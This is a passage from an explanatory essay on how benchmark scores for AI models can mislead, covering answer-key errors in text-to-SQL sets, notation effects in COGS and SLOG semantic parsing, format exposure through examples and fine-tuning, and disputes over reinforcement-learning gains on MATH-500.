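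The 100 items are enough to show that errors in the answer key can change a score by many points and reorder a leaderboard, but not to establish that CHESS is the best of the 16 systems. The new ranking also depends on how much of each item is corrected. When Jin and colleagues had people correct only the reference queries, not the questions, the ranking correlated at 0.59 with the ranking on the fully corrected items.

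### Corrected releases

The BIRD team has revised its answer key more than once. According to BIRD, a cleaned development set in September 2023 raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%, so the weaker model gained more. The team's official collection, birdsql's *BIRD-SQL*, now includes another corrected set, dated 6 November 2025. The release notes posted by xia01ongLi (2025) describe clearer questions, revised hints and corrected queries. The changes are large enough to matter to anyone who builds on BIRD. *BIRD Obfuscation*, a question set derived from it, leaves out 2,739 questions after a comparison with the official corrected development set and a filtered training set.

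Jin and colleagues audited the 20 August version of Spider 2.0 and the first version of BIRD Mini-Dev. The Spider team then updated the Spider 2.0 reference queries on 29 October 2025. The audit's error rates of 52.8% and 62.8% therefore describe the older files, which most published scores also used. These rates cannot be assumed to hold for the new releases without a fresh audit, and scores on the new and old files are not comparable.

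Jin and colleagues have also released two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. One changes only the reference queries, while the other also resolves ambiguities in the questions. The first is better for checking an existing low score. Because its questions are unchanged, an evaluator can rescore the system's saved queries, and any change in the score comes from the corrected answer key. The second requires running the system again on the revised questions.

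### Ambiguous questions with one stored answer

Some failures remain even when the scoring rule is sensible and the reference query is a fair answer to the question. When Walter and Bast inspected a random sample of GRASP's results, they found questions with two reasonable readings, where the system had chosen a different reading from the annotator. They give no count, and they also found plenty of real errors, such as properties the model had invented. Jin and colleagues found ambiguity or an unclear output format in about 16% of BIRD Mini-Dev items and 15% of the public Spider items.

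Ambiguity may be more common in working databases than in benchmarks. *BenchPress* (Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues, 2025) describes a data warehouse at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where several queries can often answer the same question, partly because its tables overlap in meaning.

Short requests make the problem worse. Frank and colleagues wrote each Jira request in four styles. The models averaged 89.3% on the most literal style, which spells out every field, and 26.4% on the shortest. Frank and colleagues conclude that current models are brittle when the wording varies, but some of the short requests also omit conditions that the stored answer depends on. For example, the stored answer for "Stale new features" looks for feature requests that nobody has updated in 90 days. A system that chose 60 days would have understood the request but would return a different list. For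 requests like this, the score measures how often a model guesses a number that the user never gave. Other short requests state every condition, so the 26.4% average combines both kinds of request.

As with unstated requirements in coding tasks, a vague question is fair if a competent person could infer its meaning, for instance that "newest" means the latest date. If several readings are equally likely and the stored answer reflects only one, the question is unfair because two systems that understand it equally well can get different scores.

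Auditors do not always agree on whether a question is ambiguous. One of BIRD's questions asks how many male patients met certain conditions. The reference counts examinations, so a patient with three examinations counts three times. The output that Klopfenstein and colleagues print counts each patient once. They call the question ambiguous because a hospital might want to know its workload. Jin and colleagues treated omissions like this as mistakes in the reference. Jin and colleagues' reading seems better here, because the question asks for patients.

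An auditor can check a disputed item by writing a query for each reading and running both. If the two results are the same on the test data, the ambiguity did not affect the score. If they differ and the system's result matches one of them, the failure is not evidence that the system lacks skill. The auditor can then report the score twice, once counting those items as failures and once as passes.

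## Rewriting the required notation while keeping the meaning

To test whether the required notation led a system into wrong answers, an evaluator translates the required outputs into another notation with the same meaning, retrains or retests the system, and compares the scores. Rescoring saved outputs can't show this, though it can recover correct answers that the scorer rejected. If the failure disappears under the new notation, the old notation was at least part of the cause. If it remains, the features that the evaluator changed were not the main cause, though other features may be.

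The best worked example concerns COGS, a benchmark that Kim and Linzen published in 2020 to test whether a system can interpret new combinations of familiar words and phrases. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) altered COGS in several ways and trained two small models from scratch on each version. One, with about 4 million parameters, was a Transformer, the network design behind current language models. The other, with about 9 million, was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. Both learned only from the benchmark's own examples, so the results can't be applied to large language models without further evidence.

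### How COGS writes down a meaning

A system tested on COGS receives an English sentence and must return its logical form, a formula that states who did what to whom. Here is one sentence, adapted from Wu and colleagues, in COGS's notation and two later ones.

| Notation | "A zebra wanted to sleep" |
|---|---|
| COGS | `zebra(x_1) AND want.agent(x_2,x_1) AND want.xcomp(x_2,x_4) AND sleep.agent(x_4,x_1)` |
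| ReCOGS | `zebra(47); want(22) AND agent(22,47) AND xcomp(22,9) AND sleep(9) AND agent(9,47)` |
| Variable-free | `want(agent=zebra, xcomp=sleep(agent=zebra))` |

In the first row, `x_1` is the zebra, `x_2` is the wanting and `x_4` is the sleeping. The agent is whoever performs the action, and `xcomp` links the wanting to what is wanted. `x_1` is the agent of both verbs, so the zebra that wants is also the one that would sleep.

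The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, so "zebra" is word 1 and "sleep" is word 4. In "A cat rolled Lina" the cat is `x_1`, and in "Lina rolled a cat" it is `x_3`. Changing the numbers consistently doesn't change the meaning, just as replacing *x* with *y* throughout an equation doesn't. But COGS scores by exact match, so a model that wrote `x_7` for the zebra everywhere would score 0.

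This numbering rule is a dataset convention that a system can infer, because every training example follows it. Models learn it, scoring close to 100% on test sentences of the same kinds as the training sentences. They do worse on average on COGS's 21 generalisation splits, groups of test sentences that differ from the training sentences in one chosen respect. In the 18 lexical splits, a known word takes a new role. In the three structural splits, a phrase appears in a new place or nests more deeply than before. On one structural split, all nine earlier systems that Wu and colleagues list scored 0%. These scores could reflect inability, or a convention that breaks down on new sentences.

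### Deleting symbols that carry no meaning

COGS writes each variable as an `x`, an underscore and a number, which are three separate tokens (the units in which a model reads and writes). In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues deleted the `x` and the underscore and changed nothing else.

The deletion helped most with names. The name Paula, for example, appears in training only once, as a one-word example. When test sentences used such names as objects, as in "James rolled Paula", the Transformer's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 81.1% after the deletion. On another split, which tested a name that appeared in training as a subject but never as an object, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 91.9%. Average accuracy over all the splits rose much less, from 81.3% to 83.6%, and the structural splits did not improve significantly.

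Wu and colleagues think the cause is how often `x` follows a comma in the training answers. It does so 44,846 times, while Emma, the most frequent name, follows a comma only 4,279 times. A model that has just written a comma is therefore strongly biased towards writing `x`, even where Paula should come next. Once the `x` is removed, many different numbers can follow the comma, and none is as dominant as `x` was.

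The same deletion did not help the LSTM on the first of these splits. Its accuracy went from 21.9% to 18.1%, well within the variation between runs. When rare names served as subjects, also deleting the parentheses raised the LSTM's accuracy from 69.0% to 88.1%, but deleting the commas too lowered it to 65.4%. A notation that is harmless for one model may still hurt another.

### Adding longer examples

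Two of the structural splits test nesting, as in "Noah knew that Emma said that the cat painted". The training sentences have up to two levels of nesting, and the test sentences have three to twelve. More deeply nested sentences are longer, and under COGS's rule longer sentences need higher variable numbers. If 47 is the highest number in the training data, the model would fail on a sentence that needs 48 even if it understood the nesting, because it has never learned anything about 48.

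Wu and colleagues separated the two problems by joining existing training examples end to end and renumbering the variables, which produced long examples with high numbers but no deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 of these added, both models scored far above the best published results. None of the earlier systems they listed had exceeded 35% on either split. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) later retrained the Transformer on a version of the benchmark that includes these long examples along with other changes. The retrained model scored 52.4% on nested clauses and 40.2% on nested phrases, compared with 0.4% and 8.4% on the original.

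Unlike deleting symbols, this experiment changed the training data as well as the answers. It exposed the models to long inputs, long outputs and high numbers, so it can't show which of these had been missing. But it does rule out nesting depth as the whole explanation.

### Moving phrases to new positions

The split on which every earlier system scored 0% involves prepositional phrases such as "on the table". In training, these phrases modify only objects, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table", but in the test they modify subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned".

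Objects usually come late in a sentence, so in training the formula for a prepositional phrase always contains fairly high numbers and never comes first after the definite nouns. In a correct answer for the test sentence, this formula must come first after the definite nouns and contain low numbers. None of the Transformer's answers had this form.

Wu and colleagues kept the numbering rule but changed some of the training sentences so that modifiers appeared at a wider range of positions. In 5% of the training sentences with a prepositional phrase, they moved the object to the front ("preposing"), as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended". They also inserted the filler word "um" into some sentences to shift the numbers. Separately, they added participial phrases to both subjects and objects, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". In the logical form, they gave these phrases their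 own label, `acl`, or, in an "easy" variant, reused `nmod`, the COGS label for prepositional phrases.

| Change to the training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Preposing | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| Preposing and filler words | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| Participial phrases with their own label | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| Participial phrases, easy variant | 88.7% | 82.7% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that the zeros were mostly due to COGS's variable naming. The last two rows are the weakest part of their argument, although they look like strong support.

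### Whether the added phrases taught the answer

Participial phrases put low numbers next to modifiers, but they also show the model that a subject can have a modifier. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) separated these effects in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* by retraining the Transformer with participial phrases in both subjects and objects, and again with them in subjects only. If the trouble lay in the numbers and the order of terms, the two versions should help equally, because only subjects supply the missing low numbers. The Transformer scored 32.0% with phrases in both positions, roughly in line with the original 24.7% given the large differences between runs, but only 0.2% with phrases in subjects alone.

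In the easy variant, the restriction hardly mattered (83.8% against 81.8%). Its logical forms give "painting" the same label as "on" or "beside", so to the model it is just another preposition. A model that has seen "a man painting a spaceship" as a subject only has to swap one such word for another to handle "a man beside a spaceship". The test now measures word substitution rather than structure, so the 82.7% can't be attributed to removing a notational obstacle.

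Moisio and colleagues propose instead that models fail because COGS has too few kinds of noun phrase for them to discover that all noun phrases are interchangeable. They first rewrote the notation so that variable numbers no longer follow word positions, and used a scorer that ignores the order of terms. Accuracy on the subject split rose only from 0.0% to 2.1%. They then successively added participial phrases, adjectives, relative clauses and plurals to the training sentences, and accuracy rose to 69.3%. New verb tenses, which add no new kind of noun phrase, made little difference. With two artificial kinds of noun phrase, accuracy reached 92.4%. Adding 60% more sentences of the old kinds left accuracy at 1.7%, so the amount of data alone does not explain the gains.

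Notation still accounts for some of the failure. Preposing and filler words raised the Transformer's score to about 20% without adding any new kind of phrase, although a preposed object stands where a subject normally does, which could itself be a hint. On this split, then, the notation accounts for between 2 and 20 points, and most of the shortfall has another source.

Bruns's analysis of the remaining errors supports this. On a version of ReCOGS that keeps positional numbers, the Transformer scored 19.7% on the subject split. Bruns looked at sentences with one verb, where the agent came before the verb and the model got exactly one part of the formula wrong. In 765 of these the model got the agent wrong, and in 740 of those it named the noun nearest to the verb. For "The dog in the garden ate the cake", that would make the garden the eater, which is wrong in any notation.

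The small models made these errors because they didn't learn the right rule from the examples, not because a Transformer can't represent it. Bruns wrote a solution by hand in a programming language whose programs can be compiled into Transformer weights, and it scored 92.2% on the subject split and 100% on every other split.

### Scoring that ignores variable names

ReCOGS, the revised benchmark that Wu and colleagues built from their experiments, replaces exact match with Semantic Exact Match. Under this metric, an output is correct if a one-to-one renaming of its variables turns it into the reference answer, regardless of the order of the terms.

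Suppose the reference answer is `table(1) AND sturdy(1)`, meaning that something is both a table and sturdy. The output `table(46) AND sturdy(46)` is correct, because replacing 46 with 1 gives the reference. The output `table(46) AND sturdy(7)` is wrong, because it describes a table and a sturdy thing that may not be the table. No one-to-one renaming can turn both 46 and 7 into 1.

Semantic Exact Match, like execution match for database queries, can score saved outputs without retraining the model. It removes false rejections, but any habits the model learned from the old notation remain in its outputs. An evaluator who rescores before retraining can tell how many points each step recovers.

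The formulas in COGS are simple enough that two correct answers can differ only by renaming and reordering. In richer logics, correct answers can differ in other ways. "Not every zebra walks" and "some zebra doesn't walk" have different formulas with the same meaning, and no renaming or reordering turns one into the other. For such cases, *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) uses a theorem prover to check whether each formula follows from the other.

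### A simpler notation that leaves something out

The variable-free notation in the table of zebra formulas comes from *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2021). Models do better with it. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) reports that small models in earlier work had about 90% accuracy on COGS's lexical splits and nearly 0% on the structural ones with the original notation. With the variable-free notation, the figures were more than 95% and 10%, respectively.

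Wu and colleagues object that the new formulas don't mean the same as COGS's originals, so the high scores don't simply show that COGS's notation held the models back. `want(agent=zebra, xcomp=sleep(agent=zebra))` mentions a zebra twice, and nothing links the two mentions. If one zebra wanted a second zebra to sleep, and no zebra wanted to sleep itself, the formula would be true but "A zebra wanted to sleep" would be false. For the same reason, the notation can't distinguish "A zebra saw itself" from "A zebra saw a zebra". Wu and colleagues call the high scores partly illusory because the models no longer have to track which mentions refer to the same individual, which is one of the hard parts of interpreting a sentence.

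This can be true even though Qiu and colleagues describe their conversion as reversible. If "want to" always involves a single individual in COGS's small fragment of English, a program with this rule built in can restore the missing link and recover the original formula. The conversion is then lossless for the benchmark's own sentences, but the program supplies part of the meaning that the model had to supply before. An evaluator who rewrites a notation should therefore test whether the answers convert back and also look for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false.

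Nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from the missing links and how much from the shorter, tidier format. Research groups still use different notations. *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (2023) keeps the variables because of the distinctions they express. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports results in a variable-free notation, and *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses COGS-QL, a much simpler output format suited to language models that learn the task from examples in the prompt. Two COGS scores may therefore come from tasks of different difficulty.

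### When the old convention was helping

Wu and colleagues found ReCOGS harder than COGS overall, even though it removes redundant symbols and uses a more lenient scorer. However, the models now made at least some progress on every split.

The main reason is that ReCOGS replaces each position number with a random one, used consistently within a formula, so the zebra is numbered 47. Each original training example appears in five versions with different random numbers. When Wu and colleagues restored the positional numbers but kept the other changes, both models improved significantly. On the subject split, the Transformer averaged 4.5% with random numbers, while Bruns measured 19.7% with positional ones.

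Positional numbers gave the models a shortcut: to refer to the zebra a second time, a model could look up the word's place in the sentence again. With random numbers, it must keep track of which number it assigned to which noun. Part of the original COGS score therefore came from a regularity unrelated to meaning. Random numbers may also add a difficulty, since during training no model can predict which number the reference answer uses first. The drop from COGS to ReCOGS therefore doesn't isolate the effect of removing the shortcut.

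The same change of notation can help on one kind of sentence and hurt on another. Moisio and colleagues tested this on SLOG, a 2023 successor to COGS with 17 kinds of structural generalisation and 1,000 test sentences for each. They changed only the order of the terms in the logical form.

The answer to "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?" should mark the unknown recipient with a question mark. Under the old order, the formula gives the roles in the returning before it introduces the jacket. In training, the unknown participant had always been the one that the formula had not yet introduced, so models often put a question mark in the jacket's place too. For this kind of question, 63.2% of answers contained more than one question mark under the old order, compared with 18.1% when the formula introduced the jacket first. But on sentences with a relative clause attached to the subject, the new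 order lowered accuracy from slightly above zero back to zero.

The score may rise after rewriting because the new notation contains a shortcut that the old one lacked, so a higher score doesn't prove that the new notation is neutral. Wu and colleagues expected some researchers to keep reformatting the answers until scores went up, and they consider such experiments useful as long as the meaning is strictly the same. The risk of choosing a notation with a shortcut is smaller if the evaluator chooses the rewrites in advance and reports all of them, including those that lowered the score.

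### Where scores stand

*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) calls SLOG the current standard for this kind of test. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) gives the following scores.

| System | All 17 categories | Prepositional phrase on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AM-Parser, which uses hand-written grammar rules | 70.8% | 57.6% |
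| Wei's system, which learns its rules | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| T5, a pretrained language model | 40.6% | 0.8% |
| LLaMA, a pretrained language model | 40.1% | 28.9% |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 27.1% | 0.0% |

All the scores date from 2023 except those for Wei's system. The scorer ignored variable names and the order of terms, so differences in these can't explain the failures. Wei's system predicts grammatical types, and a program derives the formula from them. Wei found that the two ways of scoring the system agree almost perfectly.

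Moisio and colleagues raised a Transformer's average score on 13 of the 17 categories from 27.7% to 47.7%. The model was trained from scratch. They attribute most of the gain to a greater variety of noun phrases in the training data and a smaller part to the change in notation.

The leading language models of 2026 appear to have no published scores on COGS, ReCOGS or SLOG, and it would be a mistake to treat 40% as an estimate of what they can do. The old scores for T5 and LLaMA are also hard to interpret as a failure to understand English, because both models were pretrained on a vast amount of text in which prepositional phrases modify subjects. Their SLOG training data, however, contained no examples of such sentences written in SLOG's notation.

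*Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) reports a related result for GPT-4o, a somewhat newer model. It had GPT-4o translate English into logic and scored the same outputs by exact match and by logical match, each before and after standardising the names that the formulas use for properties and relations. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 8.2% under the strictest rule and 20.3% under the most lenient. Differences in form more than halved its score, but about four-fifths of its answers failed under every rule.

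### Running the check without retraining

Most people who see a low score cannot retrain the model, but they can describe a second notation in the prompt, convert the reference answers to it with a program, and test the model on the same items in both notations. The prompts should describe both notations in equal detail and give the same number of examples, or the comparison will partly measure the quality of the instructions.

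Evaluators can also change names in the question instead of the answer. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) creates four renamed versions of each of 1,051 advanced mathematics problems. A language model suggests a new name for each variable, and a program rejects any name that already occurs in the problem. Constants such as π keep their names. Some of the new names are helpful descriptions, while others are deliberately misleading, such as `primeFieldOrder` for an ordinary real number. A misleading name leaves the mathematics unchanged but gives the model a false clue, so the names in a neutral rewrite should suggest nothing about the variables.

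When the model can be retrained, one run per notation is too few. The Transformer scored 24.7% with participial phrases, but the 95% interval over 20 runs that differed only in their random starting point was 11.8% to 37.6%. If the rewrite also requires new training sentences, the evaluator needs a control like the subject-only version that Moisio and colleagues used. This control supplies the missing numbers but less evidence about the structure under test.

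## Showing the model the expected format before testing it

Some systems fail because nobody has shown them what an answer should look like. To check for this, an evaluator can keep the benchmark's notation unchanged, give every system the same exposure to the expected format before the test, and compare the scores again. If the low-scoring system gains twenty points while a competitor's score hardly changes, unequal preparation accounted for about twenty points of the gap between them. If both gain the same amount, preparation does not explain the gap.

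Preparing a model for a test can raise its score through format-learning, meaning that the model learns how answers must look but doesn't solve more of the problems. Almost any preparation that shows the format also gives the model other information, and stronger exposure gives it more.

### From a written specification to a small fine-tune

| Exposure | What every system receives | What it may learn besides the format |
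|---|---|---|
| Written specification | A description of the required output, such as column order or units | Part of the solution, if the description goes beyond form |
| Random examples | A few solved items, drawn at random from a training set | How the database stores its facts, and what kinds of question to expect |
| Similar examples | The solved items that most resemble the test question | A solution that needs only a name or a date changed |
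| Small fine-tune | Further training on some hundreds of solved items | Shortcuts peculiar to the dataset, or the skill itself |

It makes sense to start by specifying the expected format in the prompt, because a gain from a specification is much easier to interpret than the same gain from fine-tuning.

GRASP, Walter and Bast's query-writing system, gives its model written rules for queries, but models tend to stop following them during long runs. Walter and Bast therefore tried a review step in which the same model checks the finished query against the rules and can send it back for correction. With GPT-4.1 mini, this raised the score on WebQuestionsSP from 46.1 to 52.1 without giving the model any examples.

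Many comparisons test models before and after fine-tuning but omit a test in which the model is shown the expected format without being fine-tuned. In *GLARE*, Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) trained language models to turn questions about an image classifier into SQL. They tested six models with the same prompt before and after fine-tuning on 50,000 synthetic examples. The models scored between 0% and 4.4% before fine-tuning, and five of the six scored between 93.0% and 95.4% afterward. Vasu and Mangannavar conclude that the ability came from the fine-tuning and not from any knowledge of SQL the models already had.

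The details of the failures make this doubtful. Most of the untuned models' outputs were not valid SQL, and within the Gemma 2 family the share of valid outputs fell as the models grew, from 6.2% for the smallest to 0.6% for the largest. The largest model is unlikely to have known the least SQL. A better guess is that the outputs were in the wrong form, and reading ten of them would probably settle it. Qwen 2.5 14B produced 78 valid queries out of 500, and 22 of those returned the right result. That is 28% of its valid queries, compared with its official score of 4.4%, though the valid ones may have answered easier questions.

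The test also used the same 24 question templates as the training data. A program of hand-written patterns, with no language model, scored 74.4%, so a fine-tuned model could do well by learning the templates. A run with a few solved examples in the prompt would have shown how much of the improvement required 50,000 solved examples.

### What three examples did for GRASP

Walter and Bast tested GRASP with no examples, with three random examples, and with the three examples whose questions most resembled the test question. All the examples came from the training set of the benchmark being used.

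| Model | Benchmark | No examples | Three random | Three similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | WebQuestionsSP (Freebase) | 46.1 | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | QALD-10 (Wikidata) | 66.7 | 70.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WikiWebQuestions (Wikidata) | 71.5 | 70.5 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | WebQuestionsSP (Freebase) | 40.8 | 45.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | QALD-10 (Wikidata) | 61.7 | 65.1 | 65.0 |
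| Qwen2.5 72B | WikiWebQuestions (Wikidata) | 68.7 | 66.4 | 76.2 |

On WebQuestionsSP, GPT-4.1 mini gained 11.3 points with random examples and another 13.6 with similar ones, for a total of 24.9. These two gains may not separate the effect of showing the format from other effects.

Walter and Bast open their paper with the question of who was governor of Ohio at the end of 2011. To write the query, a system must know that Wikidata records offices under a property called "position held", that the start and end dates are attached to that record in a particular way, and that the end date must be optional because the person may still be in office. If the training set contains a question about the governor of Texas in 2005, its stored query shows all of this, and the system only has to look up "governor of Ohio" and change the date. A random example, such as one about the capital of Peru, would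 show what a finished query looks like but leave most of the problem unsolved.

WikiWebQuestions, which adapts WebQuestionsSP to Wikidata, supports this reading. Random examples did not help either model there, presumably because both could already write queries in Wikidata's format. Yet both models scored more than nine points higher with similar examples than with random ones, a gap that format can hardly explain.

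The split is only approximate. Random examples from WebQuestionsSP also show how Freebase arranges its facts, which is knowledge of the database, so the 11.3 points are not all due to format. An annotator's habits may also depend on the type of question, such as adding a row limit to "which" questions. Similar examples would reveal such a habit much more often than random ones, so some of the 13.6 points may be due to format.

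Each score is an average over 200 questions, so its 95% margin of sampling error is up to 7 points either way. The margin is larger for the difference between two scores. The first gain is 11.3 ± 9.7 and the second is 13.6 ± 9.3, so both are probably real, but these data can't show which is bigger. Qwen2.5 72B gained almost the same total, 25.1 points, but its two gains were 4.2 and 20.9. On QALD-10 every change is well within the margin. These margins treat the runs as separate samples. If the runs used the same questions, comparing them question by question would probably narrow the margins, and Walter and Bast have released the outputs.

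They observe that similar examples help most where the training and test questions are alike. An evaluator who wants to measure only the effect of format can instead pick examples that show every output convention but whose solutions are structured differently from the test question's.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

The idea of a small, controlled exposure is older than today's language models. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) investigates why models that did well on a standard benchmark did very badly on "challenge" versions of it. The procedure has four steps.

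1. Train a model on the original dataset.
2. Test it on the original test set and on the challenge test set, and record the gap.
3. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples, and stop when the score on original development data has not improved for five rounds.
4. Test the model on both test sets again.

Most of their challenge sets tested natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The last set in the table uses SQuAD, where a system answers questions about a passage.

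| Challenge set | What its makers changed | Gap after fine-tuning | Score on the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Added "and true is true" to the second sentence | Closed | Held |
| Negation | Added "and false is not true" to the second sentence | Closed | Held |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled a word | Remained | Held |
| Length mismatch | Added "and true is true" five times to the first sentence | Remained | Held |
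| Numerical reasoning | Used sentences about quantities | Closed | Fell |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Added a misleading sentence to the passage | About 60% closed | Fell |

If the gap closes and the original score holds, Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of variety in the original training data. On the word-overlap and negation sets, one model closed more than 90% of the gap after training on only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the number in its original training set. The model was evidently already close to handling a meaningless phrase at the end of a sentence.

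If neither score changes, they blame the model. That conclusion is a little strong, since a model that fails to adapt after a few hundred examples might adapt after many more. One of the two gaps was also only 2.5 points to begin with for one of the models. But for spelling errors, they also tried a version of the model that reads individual letters, and it did no better, so the way the model represented whole words was not the only problem.

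A rising score is most misleading in the remaining cases, where the model improves on the challenge set but gets worse on the original. One model closed the whole numerical-reasoning gap after 100 examples, which is too few to learn arithmetic from. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the items contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and that 95% of those had the answer "neutral". Three simple rules of this kind scored over 80%. On Adversarial SQuAD, the misleading sentence always came last, so a model could learn to ignore the last sentence of every passage.

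An evaluator also learns little from this method when one answer dominates the challenge set. In a set about antonyms, every answer was "contradiction", which a model can learn from a few items.

With a large language model, examples in the prompt can replace the fine-tuning, but the second test set is still worth keeping. If the examples raise the low score but lower the score on a related test that the model used to pass, the model has probably picked up a convention of the dataset.

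### Giving every model the same training

Inoculation tests one model at a time. Comparing many models is harder because each has had a different amount of practice with the task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows how easily these differences arise. It selected pretraining documents that resembled the training questions of ten benchmarks, after removing text that overlapped with the test questions. The resulting models did as well as models trained with 2.1 times the compute on data chosen by a strong standard method.

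Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, do not regard such practice as cheating, and they doubt that anyone could stop it. They propose to give every model plenty of it. They tested 56 base models, which have had general pretraining but no tuning as assistants, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). To compare models from before and after November 2023, they fitted this equation:

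A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is the model's accuracy and C is the computing power used in pretraining. Up to the threshold c, models score at the chance level r, and above it accuracy rises with slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is noise. θ is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones pretrained with the same computing power. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

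Next they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks.

As a check, they set the newer models aside and fine-tuned copies of the larger older models, those with at least as much pretraining compute as the smallest newer model. The copies outscored the originals by about as much as the newer models had outscored the older ones. Training both groups further erased that lead too, so the adjustment does remove an advantage known to come from practice.

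Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested models on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which evaluators normally score by checking which of four answers a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers instead listed the four answers as lettered options, as MMLU does, newer models had a large lead, which disappeared after all the models were trained on the multiple-choice data for MMLU. Newer models also lost their lead on MMLU when the lettered options were removed. The questions and answers were the same in both formats, so the newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions, not necessarily more knowledgeable about the subjects.

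The result for GSM8K is harder to interpret. Hundreds of thousands of worked problems can teach mathematics as well as layout, and one of the two training collections, MetaMathQA, includes reworded questions from GSM8K's own training set. The 19-point gap disappeared after training, which shows that older models could catch up, but not that they had lacked only the format. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training set raised scores nearly as much as training directly on the test set. The exposure data should therefore come from a different source than the test items, as the multiple-choice data did.

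The adjustment also changes how the models rank. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks and measured how closely the benchmarks' rankings agreed. Two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time without the training and about 88% of the time with it (a rise in Kendall's tau from 0.52 to 0.76).

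Benchmarks could rank models the same way after training and still be wrong. Models may really have different strengths, in which case benchmarks should rank them differently, and heavy training could be erasing differences that matter. Zhang and colleagues answer that without this training, even benchmarks of the same skill rank models inconsistently. They also found that the rankings after training matched how well the base models had already predicted ordinary text, so the training probably did not create the ranking.

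Zhang and colleagues recommend the adjusted score for choosing a model to adapt, and the plain score for judging a model that people will use as it is. A buyer who cannot fine-tune a model does not benefit from how well it could perform after tuning. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper from 2026, studies developers who compete on leaderboards. It proves that, under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test leads to a stable ranking by underlying quality, while current benchmarks give developers no stable strategy.

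The main practical weakness is that results depend on the choice of training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

### The dispute over reinforcement-learning gains

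In 2025 the same problem cast doubt on research reporting large gains in mathematical reasoning from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a program rewards the correct answers, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct rewards with poor or meaningless ones. Before this training, the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

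| What earned a reward | Gain in points | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Nothing (rewards at random) | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any mathematics from them. Most of these rewards produced little or no improvement in Llama and OLMo models.

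In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argued that the baseline scores were wrong, because most of the papers reported much lower scores for models before reinforcement learning than official releases or standardised tests did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. They suggested remedies such as asking for the right format, extracting answers from the text more carefully, using the recommended settings and adding a few examples to the prompt.

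They cited a standardised result of 64.3% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen model. Against that baseline, the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 points to 14.2, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5, and the model rewarded for boxing its answers scores about a point below the untrained model.

That subtraction mixes two test procedures, though. A better procedure might have raised the trained models' scores by the same 15 points, leaving the gains unchanged. Finding out would require testing both models under the same procedure. Chandak and colleagues accepted this, but said that as far as they knew the papers had not released their trained models. Their evidence shows that the reported gains are unreliable, but not how large the real gains are.

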